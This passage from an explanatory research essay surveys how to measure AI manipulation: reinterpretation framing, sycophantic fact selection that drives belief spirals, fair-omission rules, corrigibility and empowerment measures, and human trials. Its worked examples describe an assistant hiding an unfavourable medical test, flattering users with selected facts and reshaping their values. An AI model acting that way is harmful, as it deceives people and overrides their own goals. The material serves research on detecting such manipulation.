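Now the assistant tells her that the second test comes out unfavourable for everyone her age, whether or not the operation will work. If that were true, only the first result would be uncertain, and the probability of getting both results would be 0.64. This false interpretation fits the results more than three times as well as the true one. It also gives her a reason to ignore the bad result, so her belief that the operation will work rises to 75% and she agrees to have it.

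Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that persuaders face a trade-off, because interpretations that fit the facts better change beliefs less. The best-fitting interpretation is that everyone with her condition gets this pair of results. That makes the results certain, but she learns nothing from them and stays at 60%. An interpretation that raises her belief to *p* can give the results a probability of at most 0.6/*p*. Even one that made her certain of success could give them a probability of 0.6, far above the true interpretation's 0.192. This illustrates their finding that someone who has heard the truth may be easiest to mislead when the truth fits the facts poorly.

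In their *Online Appendix*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam split the effect of persuasion on a person's payoff into two parts. The first is what the person would gain by adopting the true interpretation instead of their own. The second, called the framing component, is the further change when the person adopts the persuader's interpretation instead of the true one. If the patient would have ignored both tests, the first part is 2.56. If the assistant dismisses the bad result whenever the results are mixed and otherwise explains the tests correctly, the second part is −1.92. The total is 0.64, the same as when the assistant hid the result.

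"Framing" here means interpreting the evidence, which adds a claim about what it shows, unlike the choice between "90% survive" and "10% die". A neutral restatement would keep that claim, so the method for isolating wording wouldn't detect it. The claim about her age is false and a researcher could check it, but "results like this can be hard to interpret at your age" would have much the same effect and is harder to refute. A researcher can expose this tactic by asking the assistant how reliable each test is before giving it the results. If it calls the second test unreliable only when the result is unfavourable, it is adjusting the interpretation to suit the conclusion.

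### True facts chosen to please

An assistant may select facts to agree with the reader rather than to promote a particular choice. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled the effect of this over a long conversation. They were concerned about people who became dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after talking to chatbots, and they cite almost 300 such cases documented by the Human Line Project.

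In the model, a user wants to know which of two statements is true, such as "vaccines are safe" or "vaccines are dangerous", and starts out giving each a 50% chance. She and a bot talk for 100 rounds. In each round, she voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her belief in it. The bot draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood, and tells her one of them. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

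An impartial bot picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully, while a sycophantic bot says whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced. Chandra and colleagues varied π, the probability that the bot is sycophantic in a given round, and simulated 10,000 conversations for each value. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood, which they call a catastrophic spiral.

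| | User who assumes the bot is impartial | User who knows the bot may be sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Bot may invent facts | Spirals increase with π and occur in half of conversations when π is 1 | Far fewer spirals, but more than with an impartial bot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Bot reports only true facts | Fewer spirals than when the bot may invent facts, but more than with an impartial bot even when π is 0.1 | Fewer spirals than for the unsuspecting user, but more than with an impartial bot when π is 0.2 or above |

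A bot can strengthen a false belief using only true facts. When the user voices the false opinion, an impartial bot supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic bot can support it whenever at least one of its two facts does, which is 64% of the time. Each fact multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so if she is already convinced of the falsehood, the bot's reports strengthen her conviction on average once π is above about 0.42. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that current models are sycophantic in 50% to 70% of responses. If she receives 12 more reports for the falsehood than for the truth, her confidence in it rises from 50% to more than 99%.

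Knowing about sycophancy helps the user less when the bot selects true statements than when it invents facts. The truthful bot also causes more spirals in informed users. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because selection is harder to detect than invention.

The risk to informed users is small, however. Someone who starts at 50% and updates correctly, using an accurate model of the bot, has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood. The informed user's model is accurate on average across the values of π she considers possible, so the same limit applies to her average risk. It doesn't apply to the unsuspecting user, who updates like an "ideal Bayesian" but starts with a wrong model of the bot. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a tiny increase in risk matters when a chatbot has a billion users.

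The study simulated a user instead of testing real people. The numbers in the simulation were chosen arbitrarily, although Chandra and colleagues report that the overall patterns don't depend strongly on them. The simulated user has no source of information besides the chatbot and never ends the conversation. Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, we should expect ordinary people to be vulnerable too. But ordinary people can ask a doctor or stop listening, and some are too stubborn to change their minds.

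Selecting facts to please readers also makes steering harder to measure. Suppose two patients have the same mixed test results. One says she is leaning towards the operation, so the assistant tells her only about the favourable test, and she ends up with a belief of 75%. The other says she is frightened of it, is told only about the unfavourable test, and ends up with a belief of 33%. A researcher who tests the assistant with only one patient's question, or averages the two beliefs, will miss much of the steering.

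### Rules for a fair selection

Every writer, however honest, has to leave things out. A medical record can contain hundreds of facts, and a summary that listed them all would bury the few that matter. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) used an AI system to identify omissions in real news and misinformation, and sorted them into eight types. Real news was more likely to simplify complex issues. Misinformation was less likely to leave out who was to blame or how serious the danger was, because blame and alarm were often central to the story. An omission alone is therefore poor evidence of manipulation, and a measure needs some rule for what a fair text would include.

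One candidate is to pick facts at random, as Chandra and colleagues' impartial bot does. If the assistant reported one of the patient's two results at random, her average payoff would be 1.6, compared with 0.64 for the selective text. A trusting reader's belief would also be correct given what she had been told. But when the results were mixed, whether she had the operation would depend on which one the assistant happened to report.

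Another possibility is to give both sides equal coverage. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measures imbalance by subtracting the share of unfavourable facts that a text includes from the share of favourable ones. The researchers gave 12 model configurations 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment.

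The goal hardly affected which facts the models included. Coverage of unfavourable facts fell from 99.6% to 98.5%, and coverage of favourable facts fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Order and tone changed much more. The share of pairs in which the favourable fact came first rose by about 11 percentage points, and every model described the facts in language more favourable to the institution. The models had only six facts to summarise, which Giannouris and colleagues had already chosen, so the results are reassuring about omission only when there is little to omit. An assistant working from a long medical record has far more scope to be selective.

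Equal coverage also counts facts without weighting them by importance. A summary that includes half the benefits and half the risks of an operation gets a perfect score, even if it omits the risk of death.

A better rule would require the text to include any fact whose omission would change the reader's choice. Giannouris and colleagues used a similar test when they built their scenarios, keeping only facts that could plausibly affect the decision. Under this rule, the patient gets the full 2.56. The assistant may leave out a second favourable result, because she would accept anyway, but it must include an unfavourable one.

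Materiality is difficult to judge because it depends on the reader's utilities. An assistant that reported an unfavourable result whenever there was one would serve this patient perfectly, since a single unfavourable result is enough to make her decline. But suppose another patient would lose only 6 from failure. She should accept whenever the chance of success is above 37.5%, including the 50% that mixed results imply. If she hears only the unfavourable result, she puts the chance at 33% and declines. Her average payoff with this assistant is 3.46, less than the 3.6 she would get by accepting without reading anything.

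If opposing sides each select which facts to report, no neutral author is needed. This works well with two tests, because an assistant arguing against the operation would report the result that the other assistant left out. However, *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing facts is costly, each side may disclose less because the other is also disclosing, and the reader can end up worse off than with fewer sources. If the two sides compete over interpretations instead, Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that they tend to favour stories that fit the facts so well that readers learn little from the facts. A patient with two favourable results might then keep her estimate at 60% and miss an operation she should have.

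The assistant could also skip the individual results and tell the patient what they add up to: "Taken together, your tests put the chance of success at 50%." That sentence is as short as the selective text, and it would let patients make the right choice whatever their utilities. But it is hard to verify, as Grossman points out about a doctor who tells patients he is the best ulcer doctor in the world instead of explaining his research. If the assistant added that one test was favourable and the other wasn't, the patient's surgeon could check the figure.

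## Checking that the choice still follows the person's own goals

Patients with different goals can read the same honest text and reasonably make different choices, because a chance of success that is good enough for one may be too low for another. If they all make the same choice after reading, whatever they want from the operation, their goals may have stopped affecting the decision. The wording loss can fail to detect this. A text that frightens the patient out of an operation with a 40% chance of success leaves her no worse off, but it would also frighten away someone who minds failure much less and should accept.

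### The same choice whatever the person wanted

Stuart Armstrong's *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, a post on the LessWrong forum, is about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 not to report an apparent missile launch to his superiors. Armstrong imagines that Petrov would have reported the launch if he had eaten eggs for breakfast instead of porridge, and that somebody served him porridge for that reason. Armstrong calls this manipulation, even though nobody lied to Petrov or threatened him.

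A commenter on the post suggested a definition that fits the porridge example. An agent manipulates people when it acts in a way that steers them to the same action regardless of what they wanted. If someone asks an AI for help buying shoes and would have ended up with blue ones whatever their taste, the AI has probably manipulated them. A non-manipulative AI would add to the buyer's knowledge and let the choice depend on the buyer's preferences.

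Information theory can put a number on that dependence. The mutual information between goals *G* and choices *C* is

I(*G*; *C*) = H(*C*) − H(*C* | *G*),

where H(*C*) is the uncertainty about a reader's choice when we don't know her goals, and H(*C* | *G*) is the average uncertainty left when we do. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

Suppose two kinds of patient are equally common, and both gain 10 if the operation works. If it fails, the cautious patient loses 20, like the patient in the earlier examples, and the bold patient loses 5. Accepting is worth 15*p* − 5 to the bold patient, so she should accept whenever *p*, the chance of success, is above one-third.

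| Chance of success and text | Cautious patient | Bold patient | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, neutral | declines (accepting is worth −8) | accepts (+1) | 1 bit |
| 40%, upbeat | accepts | accepts | 0 bits |
| 40%, frightening | declines | declines | 0 bits |
| 80%, honest | accepts (+4) | accepts (+7) | 0 bits |

After the neutral text, a patient's choice can only be guessed without knowing her goals but can be predicted exactly from them, so her goals provide one bit of information about her choice. After the upbeat text, everybody accepts, so knowing a patient's goals provides zero bits. The frightening text also scores zero, although it leaves the cautious patient no worse off.

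Real patients are less predictable. If 90% of bold patients and 20% of cautious ones accept after a neutral text, the mutual information is about 0.40 bits. If 95% and 75% accept after an upbeat one, it is about 0.06 bits. The gap between the two groups' acceptance rates is a simpler measure and also shrinks, from 70 percentage points to 20, but mutual information also works with many kinds of goal and more than two options. Small samples inflate estimates of mutual information. With 40 patients, the estimate averages about 0.02 bits even when choices have nothing to do with goals.

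### Only blue shoes in stock

Another commenter objected that a shop might sell everyone blue shoes by truthfully telling them it has no others. Customers would then leave with blue shoes whatever colour they wanted, although nobody had manipulated them. The last row of the table shows the same problem. An honest report of an 80% chance leads both patients to accept, and it gets the same zero as the upbeat text about a 40% chance.

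One fix is to measure how far the dependence of choices on goals falls below what it would be if everyone were informed. At 80%, informed patients would all accept too, so the fall is zero. At 40%, informed patients' choices would give one bit of information about their goals, and the upbeat text removes all of it. Comparing with a neutral restatement instead would fail if the shop were lying about its stock, because the restatement would repeat the lie and customers would still buy blue shoes.

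Including a wider range of goals also helps. A third kind of patient, who loses 60 if the treatment fails, should decline even with an 80% chance of success, because accepting is worth −4 to her. If the three kinds are equally common, the honest report now leaves 0.92 bits of dependence between patients' choices and their goals, while a text that makes everyone accept leaves none. The equivalent in the shoe shop is a customer who dislikes blue enough to walk out.

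The commenter's definition applies to an agent's overall behavior, so a researcher can also vary the facts and see how the assistant responds. If half the patients have a 40% chance and half have an 80% chance, honest reports preserve one bit in the first group and none in the second, for an average of 0.5 bits, while an assistant that is upbeat with every patient averages zero.

### Choices that depend on goals in the wrong way

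A patient's choice can depend on her goals without serving them. Suppose an assistant has learned each patient's attitude to risk, and it emphasizes failures to bold patients and successes to cautious ones. At 40%, the bold patient now declines and the cautious one accepts. Both choices go against the patient's own goals, but anyone who knows those goals can still predict the choice, so the mutual information between goals and choices is one bit, the same as after a neutral text.

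*Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, a proposal for training AI, avoids this by scoring whether people get what they asked for. Each training episode uses a hypothetical situation in which people talk about wanting a randomly chosen food, for random reasons. The AI's reward depends on the extent to which they end up with that food. A researcher could adapt the idea by randomly setting how much each simulated patient would lose from failure, letting her describe that loss to the assistant, and checking whether she makes the choice that suits her.

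Max Harms's measure of power, from *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024), also distinguishes the neutral text from the assistant that reverses everyone's choice. A person's power is the value to her of the choice she makes with her own values, minus the average value to her of the choice someone with randomly drawn values would make. After the neutral text, the cautious patient's own choice is worth 0 to her and a random patient's choice is worth −4 on average, so her power is 4. For the bold patient, those values are 1 and 0.5, so her power is 0.5. The two patients' average power is therefore 2.25 with the neutral text, 0 with the upbeat one, and −2.25 with the assistant that reverses their choices.

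Good outcomes alone don't count as power on this measure. Harms describes a queen whose servants always read her body language and bring her favourite food, whatever she orders. She eats well, but her power is zero because her orders make no difference. An assistant that guessed a patient's wishes and booked the operation without asking her would be acting like the servants.

Both kinds of measure depend on which goals the researcher considers. If 99% of patients are cautious, a neutral text about a 40% chance yields only 0.08 bits, because almost everyone declines anyway. If the measure uses people's actual mix of goals, an AI could also raise its score by making their values more varied. Harms therefore draws the random values from a fixed distribution that favours simple ones.

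Alex Turner's *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* handles the choice of distribution by taking a maximum. His subject is corrigibility, which he describes informally as an AI allowing others to modify it and not manipulating them. The formal measure is

max I(the person's policy now; the AI's policy at a later time),

given the current situation and the AI's current policy. A policy here is a rule for what to do in each situation, and the maximum is over ways of assigning probabilities to the policies a person could follow. Turner based the measure on an existing one called empowerment.

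Turner's measure runs in the opposite direction from the commenter's definition, because it captures how much the person can change the AI. Suppose a patient can ask for either plain figures or encouragement, and the assistant uses the style she chooses from then on. The measure is then one bit. If the assistant always talks patients out of asking for plain figures, the measure falls to zero.

tailcalled, in *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, asks whether the maximum covers every possible distribution of human policies. The answer matters for the patients as well. Taking a maximum over mixes of cautious and bold patients would restore the full bit for the neutral text, even if bold patients were rare. But if the mix could include someone so terrified of failure that no text would sway her, an upbeat text that swayed every ordinary patient would also score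 one bit.

### When the text changes the goals

These measures need a record of what people wanted before they read the text. Suppose an upbeat text leads a cautious patient to rate failure at −5 instead of −20. If a researcher asks about her goals only afterwards, she reports a bold patient's goals and makes a bold patient's choice, so her choice appears to follow her goals. One reply to the blue shoes definition made the broader point that a manipulator could also interfere with people's ability to imagine what they would otherwise have wanted. The commenter answered that the definition was a way to think more clearly about manipulation and would not survive unlimited efforts to get round it.

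At a 40% chance of success, accepting is worth −8 by her old goals and +1 by her new ones. We can't tell from her choice whether the text distorted her judgement or changed her goals. Asking about her beliefs separates distorted beliefs from distorted values, but it can't separate these two cases, because she correctly puts the chance at 40% in both.

Her feelings may also have changed because she learned something. If the text accurately reported that most people adjust well after a failed operation, −5 might be a better forecast of how bad failure would be for her. A researcher can check by asking what she expects her life to be like after a failed operation and, separately, how much she would mind each part of it. If only her expectations have changed, the researcher can compare them with the evidence.

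Asking the person again a month later would show whether the change was a passing reaction to the text, and offering her other risky decisions would show whether she has become bolder in general. Neither test would show that the change was good, because the effects of successful brainwashing also last and carry over to other decisions.

### Which goals should count

We can judge her choice by at least four sets of goals, and the results can differ. The table adds two invented figures to the example. Failure would have come to feel like −10 if she had never used the assistant, and like −6 if she had thought about it under ideal conditions.

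| Goals used | Value of failure | Value of accepting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | −20 | −8 |
| Without the assistant | −10 | −2 |
| After ideal reflection | −6 | +0.4 |
| After reading | −5 | +1 |

The text harmed her by the first two standards and helped her by the last two.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why neither a person's old goals nor their new ones are a safe standard. In one example, an AI can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob values each attempt to influence him at −100 while he holds his natural views and at +100 once he has changed. An AI that adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step loses 100 on the first step, recovers it on the second and comes out ahead from the third, so it will convert him if it has at least three steps. Judging every step by his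 final views gives the AI even more freedom, because his original objection no longer counts.

Holding an AI to a person's original goals would protect Bob, but it can also keep people stuck in unhealthy ones. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served his initial goals would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. An AI that serves a person's original goals may also still change them. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet, but an AI that served this ambition would push him into a life he would come to hate.

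Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards altogether and find a weakness in each.

| Standard | Goals it uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Can reward changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Ignores earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial | Those the person started with | Can prevent growth or make the later person miserable |
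| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at each moment without the AI | Gives up on the AI helping people to improve on their natural development |
| Constrained real-time | Current goals, provided they develop as they would have without the AI | May leave the AI able to do little or nothing |
| Myopic | Current goals, looking only one step ahead | Some harmful influence pays off at once, as clickbait does |
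| Privileged | One set chosen as correct, such as those reached by ideal reflection | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to have | May allow only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, unambiguous desirability, requires the AI to do at least as well as inaction by every set of goals the person could come to have. A text that soothes the patient's fear of failure passes when her chance of success is 80%, because accepting is worth +4 by her old goals and +7 by her new ones. It fails at 40%, because accepting is then worth −8 by her old goals. The rule is stricter for a more persuasive AI, which could give her more sets of goals. If the assistant could also have made her dread failure enough to value it at −60, accepting at 80% would be worth −4 by those goals, and leading her to accept would break the rule.

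We can't determine mathematically which standard is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence that seems undesirable in one story can seem desirable in another with the same numbers. Bob's −100 and +100 would also fit a pupil who resents music lessons and later loves playing.

### Goals without the AI

The goals a person would have had without the AI are appealing as a standard because researchers can estimate them from a randomised group that doesn't use it. Harms uses a version of this comparison in his measure of manipulation, which rises when an AI reduces people's power or moves their values away from what they would have been if it had done nothing. In symbols, it is

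(1 + loss of power) / similarity − 1,

where the similarity is 1 if the AI leaves the probabilities of different values unchanged and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Suppose a patient would be equally likely to end up cautious or bold without the assistant, but has an 80% chance of ending up bold with it. Using the similarity function Harms gives as an example, and assuming no loss of power, the manipulation score is about 0.21. It would be the same if the assistant had made her cautious instead, or if it had introduced her to former patients whose experience she found helpful.

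Harms regards this as a crude stopgap. It discourages an AI from helping people develop their values in ways they would welcome, even through a conversation about the history of philosophy. A reader pointed out that it would also discourage the AI from protecting people against manipulation by others. If the patient's relatives were wearing down her fear of surgery, an assistant that helped her resist them would be changing how her values would otherwise have developed.

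In reply, Harms suggested a narrower comparison, between the person's values and what they would be if the AI did nothing just at this moment. An assistant could then help the patient resist her relatives if she asked, because her values at that moment would be almost the same if it stayed silent. But this comparison makes a slow change harder to see. If the assistant moved her from −20 to −5 by one point a week, the change in any single week would not look alarming.

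*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a person's preferences change in total and how fast, measured from a baseline that depends on culture and stage of development. Where researchers can't observe preferences, the paper suggests comparing what people do in a fixed decision. For example, researchers could ask users and non-users every month whether they would have the same hypothetical operation, and track the difference. These limits would catch slow drift, but they would equally restrict a patient who was overcoming a phobia of hospitals with the assistant's help.

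### Whether counsel differs from manipulation in principle

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that any of these standards will give a principled boundary between good counsel and manipulation. He argues that people draw the boundary using an intuitive picture of free will in which a person's wants have no earlier causes. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, we trace the press back to Bob's will and say that he manipulated them. But if they press it because they want to, we don't look for what caused the want.

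People's wants always have causes, including biology, circumstances and other people. Byrnes thinks that the better an AI can model those causes, the less sense it makes to ask whether a decision came from the person or from outside. He adds that people who are good at changing what others want tend to call it inspiration or leadership, and reserve "manipulation" for influence they dislike.

Byrnes then considers existing proposals for a more precise definition. It seems to him that comparing people with how they would be if the AI did nothing would penalise the AI for stating plain facts, since these can change what someone wants. Requiring the AI to avoid any large effect on people's goals has the same drawback. He takes ideal reflection more seriously but isn't sure that it has a definite result, or that everyone would reason their way to true beliefs. Given infinite time to think, a person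 might go mad. An AI could also learn which influences people approve of, but it might gradually change what they approve of. An AI that doesn't aim at any particular change in what people want comes closest to our intuitions, but he thinks it would be bad at explaining difficult ideas. He currently guesses that no precise definition exists, or at least none that would help with AI alignment.

That conclusion is about building a rule into a future AI that might search for ways around it. A measure can be useful to a researcher comparing two texts about an operation even if it doesn't cover every possible influence. Byrnes's argument is a bigger problem for a developer who trains an assistant to score well on the measure.

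Harms replied in the comments that his comparison concerns terminal values, which are what people want for its own sake, not the plans they make to get it. Telling someone that a shop is closed changes their plan to go there without changing what they value, so his measure would allow it. Byrnes added a note to the post conceding that he may have overstated his objection. The distinction works well for the patient's scan, which changes her choice but not her utilities. It works less well for the −20 she assigns to failure, which reflects both her values and her expectations about pain, work and dependence on others. Harms still worries about an AI that warps people's values by telling them a series of facts.

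Another commenter argued that deception, at least, can be defined without a theory of free will. On this account, one party tells another falsehoods or partial truths that predictably cause false beliefs, and the second party acts on those beliefs in a way that suits the first. This definition covers an assistant that hides an unfavourable test, but not a case where a patient's beliefs are accurate and their feelings about failure have changed.

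John Wentworth gives a reason to expect that a precise definition of non-manipulation exists. He argues that a general intelligence probably solves problems by splitting them into smaller ones, and that it would fail if the parts working on them kept overwriting each other's goals, so it must contain some form of non-manipulation between its parts. Wentworth calls the argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it doesn't identify that form, and Byrnes doubts that human minds consist of such separate parts.

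Several replies would leave the boundary to human judgement. A person could tell an AI not to influence them in ways they would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. However, a clever enough AI might find methods that the person accepts at the time but would have rejected beforehand. Consent has a similar weakness. People consent to therapy and coaching, which can change what they want, but some later feel that the therapist or coach manipulated them.

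One commenter described, with low confidence, a proposal from the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. Under it, an AI may act only if the person's possible future selves, taken together across everything the AI could have done instead, would approve. Suppose that, depending on which former patients' stories the assistant chose, the patient could end up counting failure as anything from −35 to −5, with every value equally likely. Her future selves would average −20, so the assistant couldn't justify choosing the stories that lead to −5 by pointing to the one future self who was glad of them. The result depends heavily on how much weight each possible future gets. The commenter also expected the method to fail for extremely capable AI if it relied only on future humans.

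Researchers could more easily adapt a test based on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle. In its original form, the principle is that if you knew you would later think something 70% likely, you should think it 70% likely now. There are exceptions, such as opinions you will hold when drunk. A commenter proposed calling a change legitimate when the person's present self would defer to their later self in this way. Many people who expect that they would enjoy heroin and want more of it still refuse to try it, because they don't regard that change in their wants as legitimate.

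Before the patient reads anything, a researcher could therefore ask her whether she would trust her own judgement after talking to people whose operations had failed, and whether she would trust it after reading a text that made failure seem remote. If she would trust it only after the conversations, a shift from −20 to −5 would count as a change of mind if they caused it and as a distortion if the text did. The commenter admits that what makes a change legitimate is still an open question, and the patient can judge only the kinds of influence that somebody thinks to ask her about.

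## Measuring the effect on people

Knowing what a patient wanted and believed before she read a text helps researchers judge whether her choice still follows her goals, but not whether the wording changed her choice. To test the effect of wording, they need to compare similar groups of people who read the same facts in different words. Random assignment is the surest way to make the groups similar. None of the four experiments below includes every group needed for this comparison.

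### A trial with three groups

In the simplest trial that would isolate the effect of wording, one group reads the model's text, another reads a neutral restatement of it, and a third reads nothing. Beforehand, the researchers ask all participants how likely they think the operation is to work and how they value its outcomes, because the text might change both.

Participants should also have money at stake, since people may be careless about a hypothetical operation. Researchers can't ethically try to talk real patients into the wrong operation, but they can pay people according to their choices. For example, each participant could get $20 and read about a past patient whose outcome the researchers know. Participants who bet on the operation win another $10 if it worked and lose the $20 if it failed. Some people mind losing money more than others, so the researchers would first offer everyone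 a few simple bets with stated odds. Someone who risks $20 to win $10 at a 70% chance of winning, but refuses at 60%, has a threshold close to the patient's.

Suppose the trial gave the results below. Half the cases have a favourable scan. Accepting is worth +4 after a favourable scan and −8 after an unfavourable one. The group that reads nothing doesn't learn the scan result.

| Group | Accept, favourable scan | Accept, unfavourable scan | Average payoff |
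|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 30% | 30% | −0.6 |
| Neutral text | 80% | 15% | 1.0 |
| Model text | 90% | 50% | −0.2 |

The differences between the groups' payoffs estimate different effects:

- neutral text minus no text is 1.6, the effect of the facts
- model text minus neutral text is −1.2, the effect of the wording
- model text minus no text is 0.4, the effect of the whole text

The model's text helped readers overall, but its wording cancelled three-quarters of the benefit of its facts. A study without the neutral group would miss the harm from the wording. A study that only compared readers with the informed choice, which averages 2, would find a shortfall of 2.2, but people who read the neutral text also fell short, by 1.0.

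If the researchers ask people to choose before reading the text as well as after, the group that reads nothing should also choose twice, since some people change their minds without reading anything. Choosing early may make people stick to their answer, so the researchers could ask only a random half of each group for an early choice.

### Medical answers before and after reading

Cheng and colleagues ran the human study closest to the patient's situation. They used Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, to recruit 162 people who reported having medical training or clinical experience. Each participant answered about six medical exam questions, rated their confidence, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then revise the answer and the rating. Participants earned about $12 an hour whether or not their answers were right.

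The participants gave 939 answers. Their average accuracy rose from 45.7% before reading to 57.5% afterwards, and their confidence rose in 35.9% of cases and fell in 5.1%. The text from every model helped participants more than it harmed them.

| Model | Model's own accuracy | Wrong answer corrected | Harmful flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 93.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
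| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 84.5% | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.1% | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.8% | 14.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Tülu-3-8B (SFT) | 50.0% | 15.1% | 6.6% |
| Tülu-3-8B (DPO) | 50.6% | 10.1% | 3.2% |

Harmful flips, in which a participant changes a correct answer to an incorrect one, average 2.81% of all answers when each model counts equally. Fewer than half of the answers started out correct, and participants changed about 7% of those to incorrect ones.

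A simpler explanation than wording for some of these losses is that the model was wrong. Its answer was incorrect in 35% of trials, and someone who follows a wrong recommendation has responded to its content. Participants gave up 10.3% of their initially correct answers when the model was wrong and 5.6% when it was right. The published percentages imply that they gave up about 30 correct answers in the whole study, roughly half of them after an incorrect model answer. With so few cases, the difference between 10.3% and 5.6% could be chance.

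The study had no group that reconsidered without an analysis and no group that read a neutral analysis, so the 5.6% doesn't measure the effect of wording either. When the participant and the model were both wrong, the participant still moved to the right answer 17.4% of the time, so the model's conclusion can't have been the only thing that changed people's minds.

Participants' explanations don't show whether the way the analysis sounded swayed them. Cheng and colleagues classed 58.9% of the explanations they coded as authority bias, meaning that the participant deferred to the AI as a reliable or expert source. But the models were right in 65% of trials and the participants in less than half, so deferring was often sensible. It may also have had little to do with how the analysis sounded, since a participant who trusts AI would presumably defer to a plain answer too.

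### How many answers a trial needs

Adding a neutral group to this study would not have been enough, because harmful flips are rare. Suppose that 2.8% of answers flip harmfully after the model's text and 1.4% after the neutral text, so that wording causes half of the harm. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the number of answers each group needs is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

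The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Each group would need about 1,640 answers, nearly twice as many as Cheng and colleagues collected for all eight models. If wording caused only a quarter of the harm, so that the rates were 2.8% and 2.1%, each group would need about 7,600 answers.

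The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, which they aren't when one person gives several. A participant who trusts AI may follow it every time. If each person answers six questions and the correlation between their answers is 0.1, the trial needs 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 times as many answers. Each group then needs 2,460 answers from 410 people, for a total of 1,230 people across the three groups.

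Comparing individual models is harder still. GPT-5.1's harmful rate of 2.4% may represent as few as two answers out of 82. If so, the data are consistent with any true rate from about 0.3% to 8.5%, a range that includes the harmful rates of six of the other seven models. Likewise, Gemini-2.5-Pro's rate of zero doesn't mean that its analyses are harmless.

Researchers can ask fewer questions if they choose ones that participants usually get right, because a text can only change an answer from right to wrong if it was right to begin with. If 6% of correct answers flip after one text and 3% after the other, each group needs about 750 initially correct answers to detect the difference. A group that starts out right 46% of the time would have to answer over 1,600 questions to reach that number, compared with about 830 for a group that starts out right 90% of the time. But people who know the answer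 may be harder to sway, which would make the difference between the texts smaller.

A trial that measures beliefs needs fewer people than one that measures choices. In Shen and colleagues' conversations, changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 22 points on a 100-point scale. With that much variation, about 300 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 5 points. But such a trial can't show harm, since a 5-point change in belief may not hurt the patient.

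### Neutral and persuasive explanations

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* compares neutral explanations with persuasive ones. In the experiment, 320 people saw tables of facts about individuals and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone also saw GPT-4o's prediction. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of it. Each participant judged 20 cases after six practice ones and was told the right answer each time.

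This design holds the facts nearly constant, because all participants had the same table and the explanation mainly interpreted it. The explanations were also similar in length. The researchers had predicted that more persuasion would make people follow the AI more often and judge less accurately. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the AI more often when they got a neutral explanation than when they got none. Stronger persuasion didn't increase reliance further, and reliance seemed to drop back with the extreme version, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing.

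In an unplanned analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions about as much as on right ones, which may be why accuracy stayed the same. Fewer people beat the AI's accuracy after a persuasive explanation (22.5% and 23.8% in the two groups) than after a neutral one or none (31.2% and 30.0%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The finding on accuracy doesn't rule out a modest effect of wording, because each version had 80 readers. If people are right about two-thirds of the time, comparing two groups of that size will often miss a difference of less than 5 percentage points. Harmful flips of the kind Cheng and colleagues counted would be too rare to show up.

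The persuasive and neutral texts also differed in more than persuasiveness. The extreme version contained exaggerated and manipulative language, and GPT-4o wrote each explanation separately, so two explanations of one case could emphasise different facts from the table. Every explanation argued for GPT-4o's own prediction, so the experiment doesn't cover an assistant that argues for something other than its own prediction. Participants received a flat $5, and nobody made predictions without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether the AI's help was useful.

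### Promoting a book at random

Wording seems to matter much more when a model is used to sell something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose an e-book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. A randomly chosen fifth of the books on display were "sponsored".

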